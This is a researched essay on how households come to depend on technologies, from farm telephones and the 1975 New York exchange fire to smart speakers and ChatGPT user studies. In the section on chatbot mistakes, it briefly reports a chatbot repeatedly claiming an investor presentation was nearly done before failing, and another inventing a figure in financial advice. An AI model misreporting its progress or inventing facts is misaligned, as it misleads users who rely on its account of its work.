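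For this reason Fischer also looked at what farmers got for their money and what else they could buy. Many rural lines were home-made. WFIU's *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (2013), a public radio piece on Indiana, includes the memories of Ada Clarkson, whose father and several neighbours started a telephone company in 1916. They cut the poles in the woods, strung the wire and met to repair it when it fell. Lines like these were cheap to put up but expensive to replace, and by the 1930s many were wearing out. Commercial companies had little reason to take them over, because farms are far apart and the wire cost more per customer.

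Meanwhile, cars and radios were replacing the telephone for some purposes. A farmer with a car could visit a neighbour or drive into town, and a radio gave the weather forecast and market prices without a monthly bill. In Fischer's account, the car was an especially important alternative to the telephone. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because cars were also spreading in New England, where the share of farms with a telephone rose by almost ten percentage points in the 1920s.

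The decline may also have reinforced itself, because each family that gave up its telephone left its neighbours with one fewer person to call. If this effect was strong, places where nearly everybody had a telephone should have lost the smallest proportion of them. Iowa started high and its share fell by less than a quarter, while Arkansas started low and lost more than three-quarters. This fits the pattern, but Arkansas was also much poorer than Iowa, which may explain some of the difference. Other places don't fit. Nebraska started almost as high as Iowa and lost over 40%, while the West started low and lost only an eighth. Having many users probably helped, but it was not enough to keep a telephone system going.

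Some of these families had decided they could do without a telephone, but others had no choice. When the Clarksons' cooperative closed, they and their neighbours were left without one "for a long time". Other families borrowed a neighbour's telephone. One Indiana woman recalled a neighbour who took calls for her and shouted the news through the window. The census counted her household as having no telephone, although she could still receive messages.

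Lewis (2026), in *Early Last-Mile Telephones*, credits the recovery in farm telephones in the 1950s to the Rural Telephone Act of 1949, which made the cheap federal loans already available for rural electricity available for telephone lines too. Private companies, including Bell, spoke against it at congressional hearings. The loans probably helped, but the share of farms with a telephone had already risen from 25% to 38% in the 1940s, before the loans could have had much effect. The jump to 65% by 1959 also exaggerates the growth in service. The number of farms with a telephone rose by only about 17% between 1950 and 1959, while the total number of farms fell by almost a third. The farms that disappeared were probably less likely to have had a telephone.

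Even so, the loss of a million telephones shows that use of a familiar and well-liked technology can decline for twenty years. In 1920 most farm families with a telephone seem to have used it regularly but been able to manage without it. They could drive, write or ask a neighbour, and few shops, schools or officials insisted on reaching them by telephone. This was changing by the time the lines came back. Carol Kubat, another of the Indiana women, asked what anyone would do if they had to give the telephone up.

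### Twenty-three days without a telephone

The 1975 fire let researchers put Kubat's question to people who had just lived without a telephone. By then about nine in ten American households had one, and researchers studying what it meant to people generally had to ask those who still had theirs. *The Social Functions of the Telephone* (Singer, Thompson and colleagues, 1974) had done this for the Canadian government, using a questionnaire on attitudes, habits and manners. People answering such a questionnaire have to imagine life without a telephone, and they may do so inaccurately.

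On 27 February 1975 a fire broke out in the New York Telephone building on Second Avenue. The building housed the main distribution frame, the equipment that connects each customer's line to the exchange, and the fire cut off 170,000 telephones. The Association of BellTel Retirees' *FIRE! The Second Avenue Story* calls it the largest loss of telephone service from fire in the United States until the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 3,000 people worked on the repairs, and service returned on 21 March, after 23 days. Computers and People (1975) estimated that a job of this size would normally have taken eight months.

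Alan Wurtzel and Colin Turner surveyed about 190 residents of the affected area and published the results as *Latent Functions of the Telephone: What Missing the Extension Means* (1977), in a collection edited by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. The subtitle refers to the study that began this kind of research. In the summer of 1945, a strike by delivery workers stopped most New York newspapers for over two weeks, and the sociologist Bernard Berelson interviewed 60 people about what they missed. He found that people could sincerely miss something and still be wrong about why. Nearly all the interviewees said it was important to read the news, but far fewer could name a serious story they had wanted to follow. They missed the film listings, the advertisements and something to read at breakfast.

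Wurtzel and Turner found that most of their respondents had missed the telephone. They most missed contact with friends and family. A majority felt isolated or uneasy, and many felt less in control of their lives. Yet most residents could still use a telephone at work or a pay phone outside the area, and could usually make urgent calls. These phones replaced only part of what the home telephone did, because friends and relatives could no longer ring them at home.

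Few people made up for the lost calls by other means. Only a minority visited friends more often, even though many lived in one of the most densely populated places in the country. Visiting takes longer than a call and needs a better reason, so people skipped many conversations or put them off until the line was working.

Close to half also agreed that life had been less hectic without the telephone, and a similar number had enjoyed knowing that nobody could interrupt them. Many people must have felt both uneasy and relieved, which makes sense if the telephone had become partly an obligation. Before the fire, a person who wanted a quiet evening could leave the telephone ringing, but the caller might worry or take offence. During the outage, nobody could blame them for not answering.

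This relief also points to a weakness in the study as a measure of dependence. A shared outage probably understates how hard it is for a single household to give up the telephone. The residents all lost their telephones together, and the newspapers reported the cause, so friends knew why their calls did not get through and expected less of the residents for those three weeks. Someone who had given up the telephone alone, in a neighbourhood where everybody else still had one, would have had to explain it repeatedly.

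The outage also lasted only three weeks, and everyone knew that the service would come back. People therefore had no reason to rearrange their lives around its absence, and the outage was too short to tell whether they would have succeeded. A permanent loss might have hurt more at first and less after a year. The survey covered one part of one city and relied on what people remembered and were willing to say, and the researchers had no measurements from before the fire for comparison. It is reliable evidence that people felt the loss, and roughly which parts of it they felt, but not of how many were dependent on the telephone.

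Accidents like this are valuable because nobody chooses to take part. A study that asks volunteers to give something up tends to attract people who already think they can manage without it. Researchers have since used both accidental and voluntary withdrawal to study many other technologies, including AI tools.

### Ling's four conditions

The mobile phone let callers ring a person instead of a place. The writer Tom Vanderbilt said on the radio programme On the Media that the landline was in decline in almost every industrialised country. This decline differed from the one on American farms because households gave up the old telephone for a better way of being reachable, and other people still expected to reach them. About 98% of Americans now own a mobile phone, according to Lewis.

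The sociologist Rich Ling has studied how this happened since the early years of the mobile phone. In *Taken for grantedness* (2012), he treats the mobile phone as a technology of social mediation, meaning one that people use to coordinate with each other and maintain relationships. He identifies four conditions under which people come to take such a technology for granted. According to the profile *Dr. Richard Ling*, he also worked as a sociologist at the research institute of Telenor, a Norwegian telephone company. The job gave him an unusually close view of the subject, but his employer had a commercial interest in it.

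The first condition is critical mass, the point at which enough people have the technology for others to plan on it. Norwegian teenagers reached this point early. *Mobile Phones and Teenage Emancipation* (Bruns, 2007), an account of a lecture by Ling, reports that almost all of them already had a mobile phone. Critical mass need not involve a whole country. It can be enough that the few people someone contacts most all have mobile phones. *Mobile Technologies of Social Mediation* (2013), an account of a later talk, reports that in large studies of phone records, about half of a person's calls went to only two or three people, and half of all text messages to about six.

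The second is a supporting ideology, by which Ling means the shared beliefs that make a technology seem reasonable and its use respectable. Parents say that a child with a phone is safer, and people say that a phone saves time. There may be truth in both. Not everyone has to share these beliefs, and people still complain about phones at the dinner table, but people now have to justify refusing a phone rather than buying one.

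Third, the technology changes what Ling calls the social ecology, the surroundings and habits within which people make their choices. Before mobile phones, friends meeting in town had to fix a time and place in advance. With mobile phones, they could agree to meet "some time after seven" and settle the details on the way. Once this habit becomes common, older arrangements begin to disappear. Companies removed pay phones as fewer people used them, much as local shops closed once people could drive to a supermarket and fill a freezer.

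The last condition is reciprocal expectations. People expect others to be reachable and know that others expect the same of them. *The Taken-for-Grantedness of Technologies as Social Facts* (Bruns, 2008) records Ling's remark that people without a mobile phone had become a problem for their friends. After the terrorist attack in Oslo in July 2011, people, even those far from the city, rang their closest contacts almost at once and then the next closest, and anyone who failed to answer that afternoon would have frightened their family.

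### Why one person's refusal becomes everyone's problem

Suppose six friends have dinner together every Friday, and one of them, Ruth, does not want a mobile phone. A phone would cost her £15 a month. Leaving the dinners aside, she thinks it would be worth £5 a month to her, for when her train is occasionally late. The four dinners each month are worth £10 each to her, or £40 in total.

At first only one of the friends has a phone. The group still chooses a restaurant on Wednesday and everyone turns up at eight, so Ruth's refusal to buy a phone harms nobody. A phone would be worth £5 to her and cost £15, so she sensibly keeps her money and enjoys £40 worth of dinners.

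A year later the other five have phones. They now choose the restaurant on Friday afternoon, and often change it when somebody is held up at work. To include Ruth, one of them has to catch her before she leaves the office, and the group cannot change its plans after that. They are fond of her and put up with this for some months, but they begin to mention it, and then they start forgetting to tell her. Ruth misses two dinners out of four, which costs her £20 a month.

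A phone would now bring back the two dinners, worth £20, and still be worth £5 for late trains, as it was at the start. She would gain £25 for £15, so she buys one. Her decision is rational and her friends are pleased, but she is £10 a month worse off than when almost nobody had a phone. She has the same £40 worth of dinners as before, and she pays £15 for £5 worth of convenience.

Ruth's opinion of mobile phones no longer predicts whether she will have one. The price and her friends' habits predict it much better, and in that sense personal choice has stopped deciding the matter. She cannot restore the old arrangement by refusing a phone, because it needed all six friends to take part. The group could agree to go back to choosing on Wednesdays, but the other five prefer things as they are, and none of them ever chose to make life difficult for her. Once she has a phone, she will also expect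 the others to answer her messages, which makes it slightly harder for the next person to refuse.

The figures are invented, and real friends may be more patient than Ruth's. The example also leaves out much of what people enjoy about their phones, so it does not show that most people are worse off for having one. But the kind of pressure it describes is common. *Mundane Mobile Maintenance, Entrapment, and Hyper-Coordination*, a review of research on mobile phones, reports that others expect people to be more available once they have fitted a phone into their lives, which can leave them feeling trapped and guilty. The New Yorkers of 1975 described something similar when they enjoyed three weeks without interruptions.

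Ling calls the mobile phone a social fact, a term from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. A social fact, such as money or a language, exists before any particular person does, and people feel its force mainly when they try to resist it. This describes Ruth's position well. It also explains why interviews can miss this kind of dependence, since people who never resist may never notice the pressure. Vanden Abeele, De Wolf and Ling (2018), in *Mobile Media and Social Space*, argue that people overlook the role of constant connection in their lives because they take it for granted.

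### The clock and the car

Comparing the mobile phone with Ling's two older cases, the clock and the car, shows that the importance of the four conditions varies between technologies.

The clock is the closest match. Towns once kept their own local time, and few people needed to know it to the minute. As a common system of time spread, people began to arrange work, travel and meetings by it, and to see punctuality as a virtue. Today a person who ignores the time misses trains and keeps colleagues waiting. As with the phone, much of the inconvenience of refusing falls on other people, who then press the offender to change. Society depends on the system of time more than any household depends on a particular device. If timekeeping disappeared, the disruption would go far beyond the people who own clocks, yet nobody has to own one, because there are clocks in stations, in offices and on other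 people's wrists.

The car fits the first three conditions better than the fourth. It has many users, and many of them are strongly attached to it. It has also changed its surroundings more than the phone has. Roads, car parks and out-of-town shops are all designed for people who drive, and losing the use of a car can seem an almost insurmountable difficulty. But being without a car mainly affects the person who lacks one. Friends may have to offer a lift, but they do not have to give up driving to include someone who cannot drive. People depend on the car mostly because of distances, and this dependence is more like dependence on the freezer than like Ruth's difficulty.

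The car also affects small decisions that don't seem to be about transport. Ling and McEwen (2010), in *Mobile communication and ethics*, give the example of a cook who finds an ingredient missing. The cook would probably make something else without a car, but if there is one, it seems natural to drive to the shop. If enough people do this, they stop planning meals around what is in the cupboard, and a quick trip to the shop becomes an ordinary part of cooking dinner.

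These differences matter when someone wants to reverse dependence. A family that depends on its car because of distance could manage without it if the family moved house or a good bus service opened. A phone user in Ruth's position needs other people to change their habits, and she can't make that happen by buying something.

It is less clear that Ling's conditions could have predicted any of this, because he found them by looking for what three already successful technologies had in common. The farm telephone is a useful test because it failed for a time in places where the first two conditions seem to have held. In 1920 three-quarters of Nebraska's farms had a telephone, and newspapers had long praised it as the cure for rural loneliness. There is much less sign that the other two conditions held, since farm life still worked without a telephone and families who lost theirs do not seem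 to have caused serious problems for everyone else. This suggests that the last two conditions do most to make a technology hard to give up, although one case from a poor period in farming is weak evidence.

Ling's 2008 lecture, as Bruns reports it, ended by describing how these pressures reinforce each other. Once people take a technology for granted, their attitude influences what others buy, and those purchases make the technology still more normal. The stronger this loop becomes, the harder it is for anyone to steer how the technology develops. Ruth could have persuaded her friends to keep Wednesday planning when two of them had phones, but five had them by the time she had a reason to try.

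## Smart speakers

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection that plays music, sets timers or answers questions when somebody says its name. The best known are Google Home and Amazon's Echo, with its assistant Alexa. They were the first AI assistants to have their own device in many homes, and they spread quickly. They have not put people under the kind of pressure that led Ruth to buy a phone when her friends began to arrange their Fridays by phone. Most households seem to have settled on a few small uses that they could easily replace, although some older and disabled people may have more to lose.

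### A quarter of American homes in four years

The first smart speakers went on sale in 2014. *Externalized Domestication*, by Brause and Blank, cites surveys that found smart speakers in 24% of US households by 2018 and 20% of UK households by 2019. AnswerLab (2018), a research firm, reported that 18% of US adults had one, or about 43 million people. This figure is probably lower partly because AnswerLab counted people instead of households, and a couple may think of their speaker as belonging to only one of them. Freezers took most of the 1970s to reach a similar share of British households.

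Unlike freezers, the smallest speakers were cheap enough to give as presents. The Echo Dot was Amazon's best-selling item in the 2017 holiday season, and AnswerLab pointed out that many of the new users had received theirs as a gift rather than seeking one out. These households skipped much of the usual process of appropriation. The Brennans had to imagine a use for their tablet and agree to pay for it, but people who were given a speaker didn't have to do either. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to how many people wanted a speaker for any particular purpose.

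Most households already had some idea of what a talking computer was. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes how Humphry and Chesher (2021) applied the idea of pre-domestication to voice assistants, which people knew from decades of films about computers such as HAL. Manufacturers drew on these associations when they chose the assistants' voices and names. But between about 2014 and 2018 they advertised fairly modest abilities, such as reporting the weather, and households gradually discovered other uses.

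### What people asked for

Amazon and Google store the commands people give, so researchers do not have to rely on people's memories. *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants* (Bentley, Luvogt and colleagues, 2018) analysed 65,499 commands from 88 homes with a Google Home. According to Brause and Blank, the median household in this study gave 4.1 commands a day. Music accounted for 40% of the commands and information for 17%.

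Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published figures for the same Google Home logs together with 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users. People used both assistants mainly to play music, search for information and control connected devices such as lights. Mozilla's averages of 23.2 commands a day for Google Home and 18.2 for Alexa leave out the days on which nobody spoke to the speaker. Over the whole period, which averaged 110 days for Google Home users and 210 for Alexa users, the commands come to about seven a day for Google Home and eleven for Alexa. Many of the speakers must have gone unused for whole days at a time.

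These households were also early buyers, since the logs end in 2017, and were probably keener on their speakers than people who received one as a gift. Even so, Bentley and colleagues found that they tried few new kinds of request over time. They did give particular commands at particular times of day, a sign of incorporation, but the speaker had become only a small part of their daily routine.

*Demystification of Technology*, by Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues, reports similar findings from later research with 35 households over three years from February 2020. Sixteen of the households had never used a voice assistant at home. The researchers built a web tool that showed participants their stored commands on a timeline, sorted by type. Most commands were so ordinary, such as setting timers and playing music, that participants felt reassured about their privacy. Only a few kept using the tool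 on their own initiative.

Pins and colleagues also summarise earlier studies in which people deliberately kept their commands short or trivial, some because the assistant often misunderstood them and others because they worried about who might be listening. So people's narrow use of speakers partly reflects what the devices could do at the time and is weak evidence that people want nothing more from an assistant.

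Some researchers think that counting commands misses more important changes. *Vocal infrastructuring in the smart home* (2026), a study of ageing and voice assistants, argues that installing the assistants leads to "silent yet profound" transformations, including changes in how the home sounds and how people imagine it. This is a fair warning, but dependence would mean that residents find it hard to go back, and a home can sound different without that happening.

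### How one speaker affects other devices

In the summer of 2018, Brause and Blank interviewed 12 smart speaker users for 15 to 90 minutes each to learn how the speakers had become meaningful to them, which a list of commands cannot show. Besides convenience and entertainment, they found six kinds of use: companionship, self-control and productivity, help with sleeping, health care, peace of mind, and making the home more accessible. Susan, who lived alone, talked to her speaker to hear a voice in the house. Emily set five-minute timers to make herself concentrate.

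Nine of the 12 also used a speaker together with other devices or with people elsewhere. When Adam said "good night house" every evening, the speaker switched off the downstairs lights and amplifiers and turned on the bedroom lights. Andrew had planned to buy one or two speakers but bought more so that he could follow a podcast from room to room. Brause and Blank argue that domestication theory has no good term for this, because it deals with one device at a time. They propose adding a process called externalization, the effect that networked devices have on each other's domestication. Adam's lights, for example, became part of a bedtime routine because of the speaker. The effect can also cross between households, as when Peter put an Echo Dot in the home of an 89-year-old friend so that she could call him if she fell.

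Externalization matters for dependence because each device someone connects to the speaker adds to what would stop working without it. How much it matters depends on the person's alternatives. Brause and Blank's cases contain enough detail for a rough judgement, although they did not set out to measure dependence.

| Use | What the person could do without the speaker | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
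| Adam shuts down the house at night | Walk round and switch things off | Reliance |
| Daniel turns on the lights in a house where the first switch is across the room | Cross the room in the dark, or leave a lamp on | Reliance |
| Peter and his wife update a shopping list while one of them is out | Ring or send a message | Reliance |
| Peter records when he took a pill | Write it down | Reliance |
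| Peter's elderly friend turns on a lamp that she finds hard to reach | Struggle with the switch, or ask for help | Possibly dependence |
| She calls Peter after a fall | Wear an alarm, or have more frequent visitors | Possibly dependence |

It is unclear whether Peter's friend depends on her speaker, because a device can be very useful to someone who does not yet depend on it. When Peter installed it, she still had all her other ways of getting help. If Peter and others later visited less often because they knew she could call, taking the speaker away would leave her worse off than before she had it. The interviews do not show whether this happened. A count of her commands would not show it either, since she might go a whole year without calling for help and still need to be able to.

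Brause and Blank also cite Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater (2018), who found that speakers were easier for disabled people to use than other devices and made them more independent in everyday life. In a three-month trial, 19 women aged 75 to 90 tried Google Home speakers at home, and the researchers found three distinct patterns. Some of the women made the speaker a large part of their lives and kept experimenting with it, while others did not.

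The people Brause and Blank interviewed probably had more elaborate arrangements than most, because they were volunteers recruited mainly through online groups for people interested in smart speakers, and seven of the 12 described themselves as technically proficient. The connected devices also hadn't replaced the older ways of doing things. Adam, for example, could still use his light switches. If builders began to leave out switches because they expected residents to use voice control, homes would come to depend on it, much as Shove found with air conditioning.

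### Would families miss it?

The best evidence about families' feelings over time comes from *Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?* by Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues. They surveyed 128 parents with a voice assistant at home every six months for two and a half years. The parents reported how often they and their children used it and how connected they felt to it. They also rated how useful it was, how human it seemed, and feelings such as enjoyment, or sadness when it was gone.

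Parents who enjoyed the assistant and felt sad when it was gone used it more. Few parents thought of it as a friend, and doing so made no significant difference to how often they used it. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that parents value the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool and resist seeing it as a friend. Susan's use of her speaker for company therefore seems to have been unusual, at least compared with these parents, who all had children at home to talk to.

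People can be sad to lose a device without depending on it, just as someone who loses a favourite mug can drink from another the next morning. The New Yorkers who lost their telephones in 1975 had a more practical problem, because their friends could no longer ring them at home. The parents also answered for their children, and parents who had put their speaker away may have been less likely to keep filling in surveys about it.

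None of these researchers took the speakers away, so their studies cannot show directly how people would have managed without them. But the comparison with older technologies suggests why so little dependence has developed. People came to need a freezer partly because shops began to sell frozen food. Schools, shops and employers have not reorganised around the smart speaker in this way. Of Ling's four conditions, perhaps the first two hold, since many people own a speaker and most can give a respectable reason for having one. The other two do not hold, because homes still have light switches and kitchen timers, and almost everyone has a phone that can play music or look up the weather. If a family unplugs its speaker, its friends have no reason to mind and may not notice.

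### Whoever sets it up can see what the others say

Anyone in the room can usually speak to a smart speaker, even a child too young to read. At Emily's dinner party, the guests played a song-guessing game, and everyone could take part because nobody had to run it. But the household's records are usually in one person's account. In the study by Pins and colleagues, this person was the administrator, who had set up the assistant and could see what it had recorded. The study included 24 male and 11 female administrators. Earlier studies also suggested that administrators tend to be men interested in technology.

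The web tool made this imbalance visible to the administrators. Some realised from the timeline that they were watching what others in the household had done while they themselves were at work. One reason people gave in the final interviews for returning to the tool was to find and delete insults that others had directed at the assistant. The other residents did not take part in the study, so it is unclear how many knew that somebody could read their commands, or whether they would have minded.

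A parent can read a list of a child's smart speaker commands at the office, which is much less noticeable than looking over the child's shoulder at a tablet, where the child would probably notice. After submitting their article, Brause and Blank came across a newspaper account of a husband who had used smart speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife at home. One published case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a person can lose control to a device without depending on it, since the wife would have been no safer if she had never spoken to the speaker herself.

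Brause and Blank also cite Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018), who found that control over a speaker followed the existing "politics of the home". Families with strict rules about television, for example, might be expected to have strict rules about the speaker. Domestication researchers would predict this, and it probably describes everyday use well. But the administrator's access to the records is a new power. It comes from how companies design accounts, and one person may gain it without the household discussing it.

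Speaker use also differs within and between families. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, interviewed 18 families and compared what they said with their Google Home logs. They found substantial differences between adults' and children's use over a long period, and described how parents influenced what their children did. *The Google family home* surveyed 370 Dutch parents who had owned a Google speaker for at least six months, and found six common types of use, which differed in how often the family used the speaker, what for, and who used it.

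### Devices that people gave up

Households could also adopt a speaker without coming to rely on it, and leave it unused for long periods. *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (Long and Chilton, 2023) identifies four design challenges behind this disuse. The complaints Brause and Blank heard were mostly practical. Speakers came on by accident, missed the context of a request or would not work with another company's products, and new owners often did not know what they could ask for.

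Equipment that changes the home can be harder to fit into household life. In one field trial, researchers followed ten households for nine months as they learned to live with smart-home technology. The households took three different paths, all involving negotiation, conflict and resistance, and learning to use the equipment took work. People can ignore a speaker that nobody likes, but automatic heating or lighting affects everyone in the house, even if only one person is enthusiastic about it. This probably makes disagreement more likely, and it leaves more of the work to the person who understands the system.

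The Humane AI Pin, a small computer worn on clothing, and the Rabbit R1, a handheld device, went on sale in 2024. Their makers promised AI assistants that could take over many of the tasks people did on their phones. *Beyond the Hype* studied early adopters of both devices. Marketing had encouraged them to buy, and when the devices did not meet their expectations, many became frustrated or stopped using them.

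Early Echo buyers often wanted little more than music and timers, and the speaker could handle both. The Pin and the R1 had to compete with phones that their owners already carried and knew how to use, and Haddon observed that such an alternative makes a device easier to give up. Even satisfied Pin owners had to stop using most of the device's features in February 2025, when Humane sold much of its business to the computer company HP and shut down the Pin's online services.

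Domestication failed at different points in these cases. Many buyers of the Pin and the R1 never made the device part of their routines. The households in the field trial had the equipment installed in their homes but still argued about how to live with it.

### A new assistant in an old speaker

The logs and interviews from before 2020 cover assistants that recognised a limited range of commands. Amazon has since begun to replace these with Alexa+, and Google with Gemini for Home. Both use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can run on speakers that people already own.

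*One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can’t Do Its Job* (Cohen, 2026) reports that by August 2026, a year after the two companies rebuilt their assistants, both the magazine Consumer Reports and the technology podcast The Vergecast had found that neither could reliably control the devices in a home. The article also describes a price war that was pushing the cost towards zero. It is weak evidence, because it reports other people's tests, and the website bills Cohen as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI may have written it. If the article is right, the new assistants were struggling with one of the three things that people most often asked the old ones to do.

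Suppose the Brennans received a smart speaker from an aunt in 2018 and put it in the kitchen. Mr Brennan listens to the radio on it, and the children set timers. The family has never made rules for the speaker because these uses didn't call for any. One morning, after an upgrade, it can discuss an essay with their daughter or advise Mrs Brennan about a quarrel at work. The family argued for a month before buying their tablet, but the upgrade involved no purchase to prompt a similar argument.

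Such a household appropriated the speaker years before anyone could know what it would become. The speaker already has a place in the kitchen and a part in the family's routines, and the new assistant takes over both. The Brennans can still object, but they now have to notice the change and act to undo it, if the company lets them. They could refuse the tablet simply by not going to the shop. A free upgrade also removes the question of whether the new abilities are worth paying for, which is often what prompts a couple to discuss a purchase.

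The upgrade may not lead to re-domestication in Peil and Röser's strict sense. People who have spent years giving short commands may go on setting timers, much as the German couples left their laptops in one place. Or the change may come slowly, as one family member discovers something the assistant does well and the others copy them. The studies of older speakers found that people explored little, but they cannot settle this because those speakers had few features to explore.

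An upgrade can also make a speaker worse at something a household relies on. If the new assistant no longer understood "good night house", Adam would have to walk around switching off lights until somebody fixed it. He would then discover how much he relied on the old command without having agreed to give it up, because Amazon would have made that decision for everybody with the same speaker.

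## Chat assistants in daily life

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. People could use it by typing a question in a web browser, without buying or installing anything. By late 2026 the company counted more than a billion users a week, and researchers had begun to ask some of them the same questions that earlier researchers had asked about televisions and telephones. Their studies show that people quickly made assistants part of their daily lives and often felt more capable as a result. There is much less evidence of dependence, and the clearest case is a woman who had already lost most of her other support.

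### More than a billion users, and a smaller share of work

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). The research firm Sacra put the figure at 1.2 billion by 2 November 2026. About one user in twelve was paying, based on December 2026 figures in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews.

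These totals come from OpenAI and can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). But an outside firm, Sensor Tower, also estimated that the app had reached a billion monthly users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026).

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That was an average of three or four a day for each of its 700 million weekly users at the time. The median household in the Google Home study gave its speaker about as many commands, so the two differ little in how often they are used. They differ more in what people use them for, since few people ever asked a smart speaker for advice about a divorce.

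Most of this use is now personal. About 47% of messages concerned work in June 2024 and 27% a year later, according to OpenAI research reported by Gizmodo. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work messages up to December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

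The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT very probably rose in the year to June 2025, even though their share of all messages fell. This would be true if total messages grew by more than about three-quarters, and weekly users increased from 500 million to 700 million between March and August 2025 alone, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. Some work has probably also moved to accounts that employers pay for. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes those accounts and the company's programming tool, Codex.

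People also ask for different things outside work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that they are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as they are outside it, where they mostly want information or an explanation. An employer may notice if an employee's drafts get worse, but nobody has the job of checking the advice people get at home about a rash or a quarrel.

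### Assistants that nobody chose to bring in

Opening a ChatGPT account is a choice, but one person can make it without involving the rest of the household. The Brennans' daughter could sign up on the bus, without the kind of argument that came before the tablet. Many people have not even made that choice, because companies added assistants to software they already used.

In April 2024 Meta put an assistant into the search bars of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook in the United States and several other countries. The next month Google began showing American users AI-written summaries above its search results. Apple connected Siri, its phone assistant, to ChatGPT in December 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to the household version of its office software in most countries and raised the software's price.

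Some of these features were easier to refuse than others. iPhone owners had to agree before Siri would pass anything to ChatGPT. Google and Meta at first offered no setting that removed the new feature altogether, though people could scroll past it. Microsoft's existing subscribers could keep the old price by moving to a plan without Copilot. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued the company, alleging that customers learned of this plan only if they started to cancel.

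Appropriation describes this poorly, because the household never considers whether to adopt the assistant. Objectification also changes, because Microsoft chose where Copilot appears on the screen and put it where people would keep noticing it.

However, having access to an assistant does not mean people will use it. Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026), in *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens*, found that 54.5% of Croatians used AI tools. The others mainly said that they knew too little about the tools, were not interested or did not trust them, and the researchers concluded that domestication often fails at the appropriation stage. Only 23.6% said they did not use AI at all, so the non-users presumably include some people who use it rarely. Others may not count reading the summary above their search results as using AI. As more software includes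 an assistant, it becomes harder for people to report accurately whether they use AI.

Built-in assistants could also weaken the alternatives. If people searching the web read only the summary, the websites it draws on lose visitors and some may close, much as laundries closed when families bought washing machines. People who had never chosen the assistant would then find it harder to do without.

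### What 51 people felt they had gained

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Like the domestication researchers, they went into people's homes and offices. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 40 of the 51.

Each main participant first recorded a video diary of three good or bad experiences with an assistant, showing the conversation on screen and explaining what had happened. A researcher then interviewed each of them for about two hours, often looking through recent conversations with them. In each city, four participants also brought a friend or relative to a joint interview, so that the researchers could compare what people said about their habits with what someone close to them had seen. Twelve people could respond to the researchers' first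 interpretations in a further online interview.

The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action and shape the world around oneself. They sorted it into five kinds.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Finish particular tasks | Liam photographed a broken door and found out what the part he needed was called |
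| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used philosophical conversations to put thoughts in order |
| Affective | Understand and manage feelings | Angela calmed down enough to see a situation clearly |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy compared an interviewer's personality profile with his own |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Koh learned enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating a son |

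Most people reported more than one kind of gain. Structural gains were the rarest, and participants generally did not feel that assistants gave them any influence over government, the labour market or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. People can feel more in control of their own affairs while believing they have no say in larger changes.

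All five are feelings, and nobody checked the results that people credited to AI. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed that better emails had won her respect and higher pay. Angela believed that a chatbot had helped her reverse her prediabetes. Both may be right, but Charmaine might have got her pay rise anyway. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory, or may come with the loss of abilities that people will want later.

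### Why mistakes did not put them off

Rhonda, a business owner in the United States, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she believed had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A chatbot gave an American medical student investment advice that included an invented figure. He laughed it off because he had never expected the chatbot to be reliable.

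Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust is a poor explanation for this behaviour. In older theories, people gradually come to trust a machine as it performs well and stop trusting it when it fails. These participants seemed instead to weigh the possible harm from a mistake against how much more capable the assistant made them feel.

This probably describes the participants well, but the researchers chose their main participants for their daily chatbot use, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. The study therefore cannot show that errors rarely drive people away, although it can explain why some people stay.

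Rhonda's case is also better evidence of reliance than of dependence, since she could still make the presentation. Travis, another American, was less sure of his own abilities. When he needed to add up a simple sum, his first impulse was to ask a chatbot. He had to resist it, and told himself that he was getting dumb, though he could still do the sum. Valerie, in Singapore, spent the time she saved on two-hour lunches with colleagues and worried about becoming too reliant. Neither she nor Travis planned to use AI less.

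### Unsettled lives and wider use

People with unpredictable lives tended to use assistants for more things, including more sensitive ones, and reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She consulted a chatbot about grief, food, men and trouble at work, and called it her "big sister". By contrast, Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong circle of friends, saw AI purely as a tool and used it for administration, lesson planning and proofreading.

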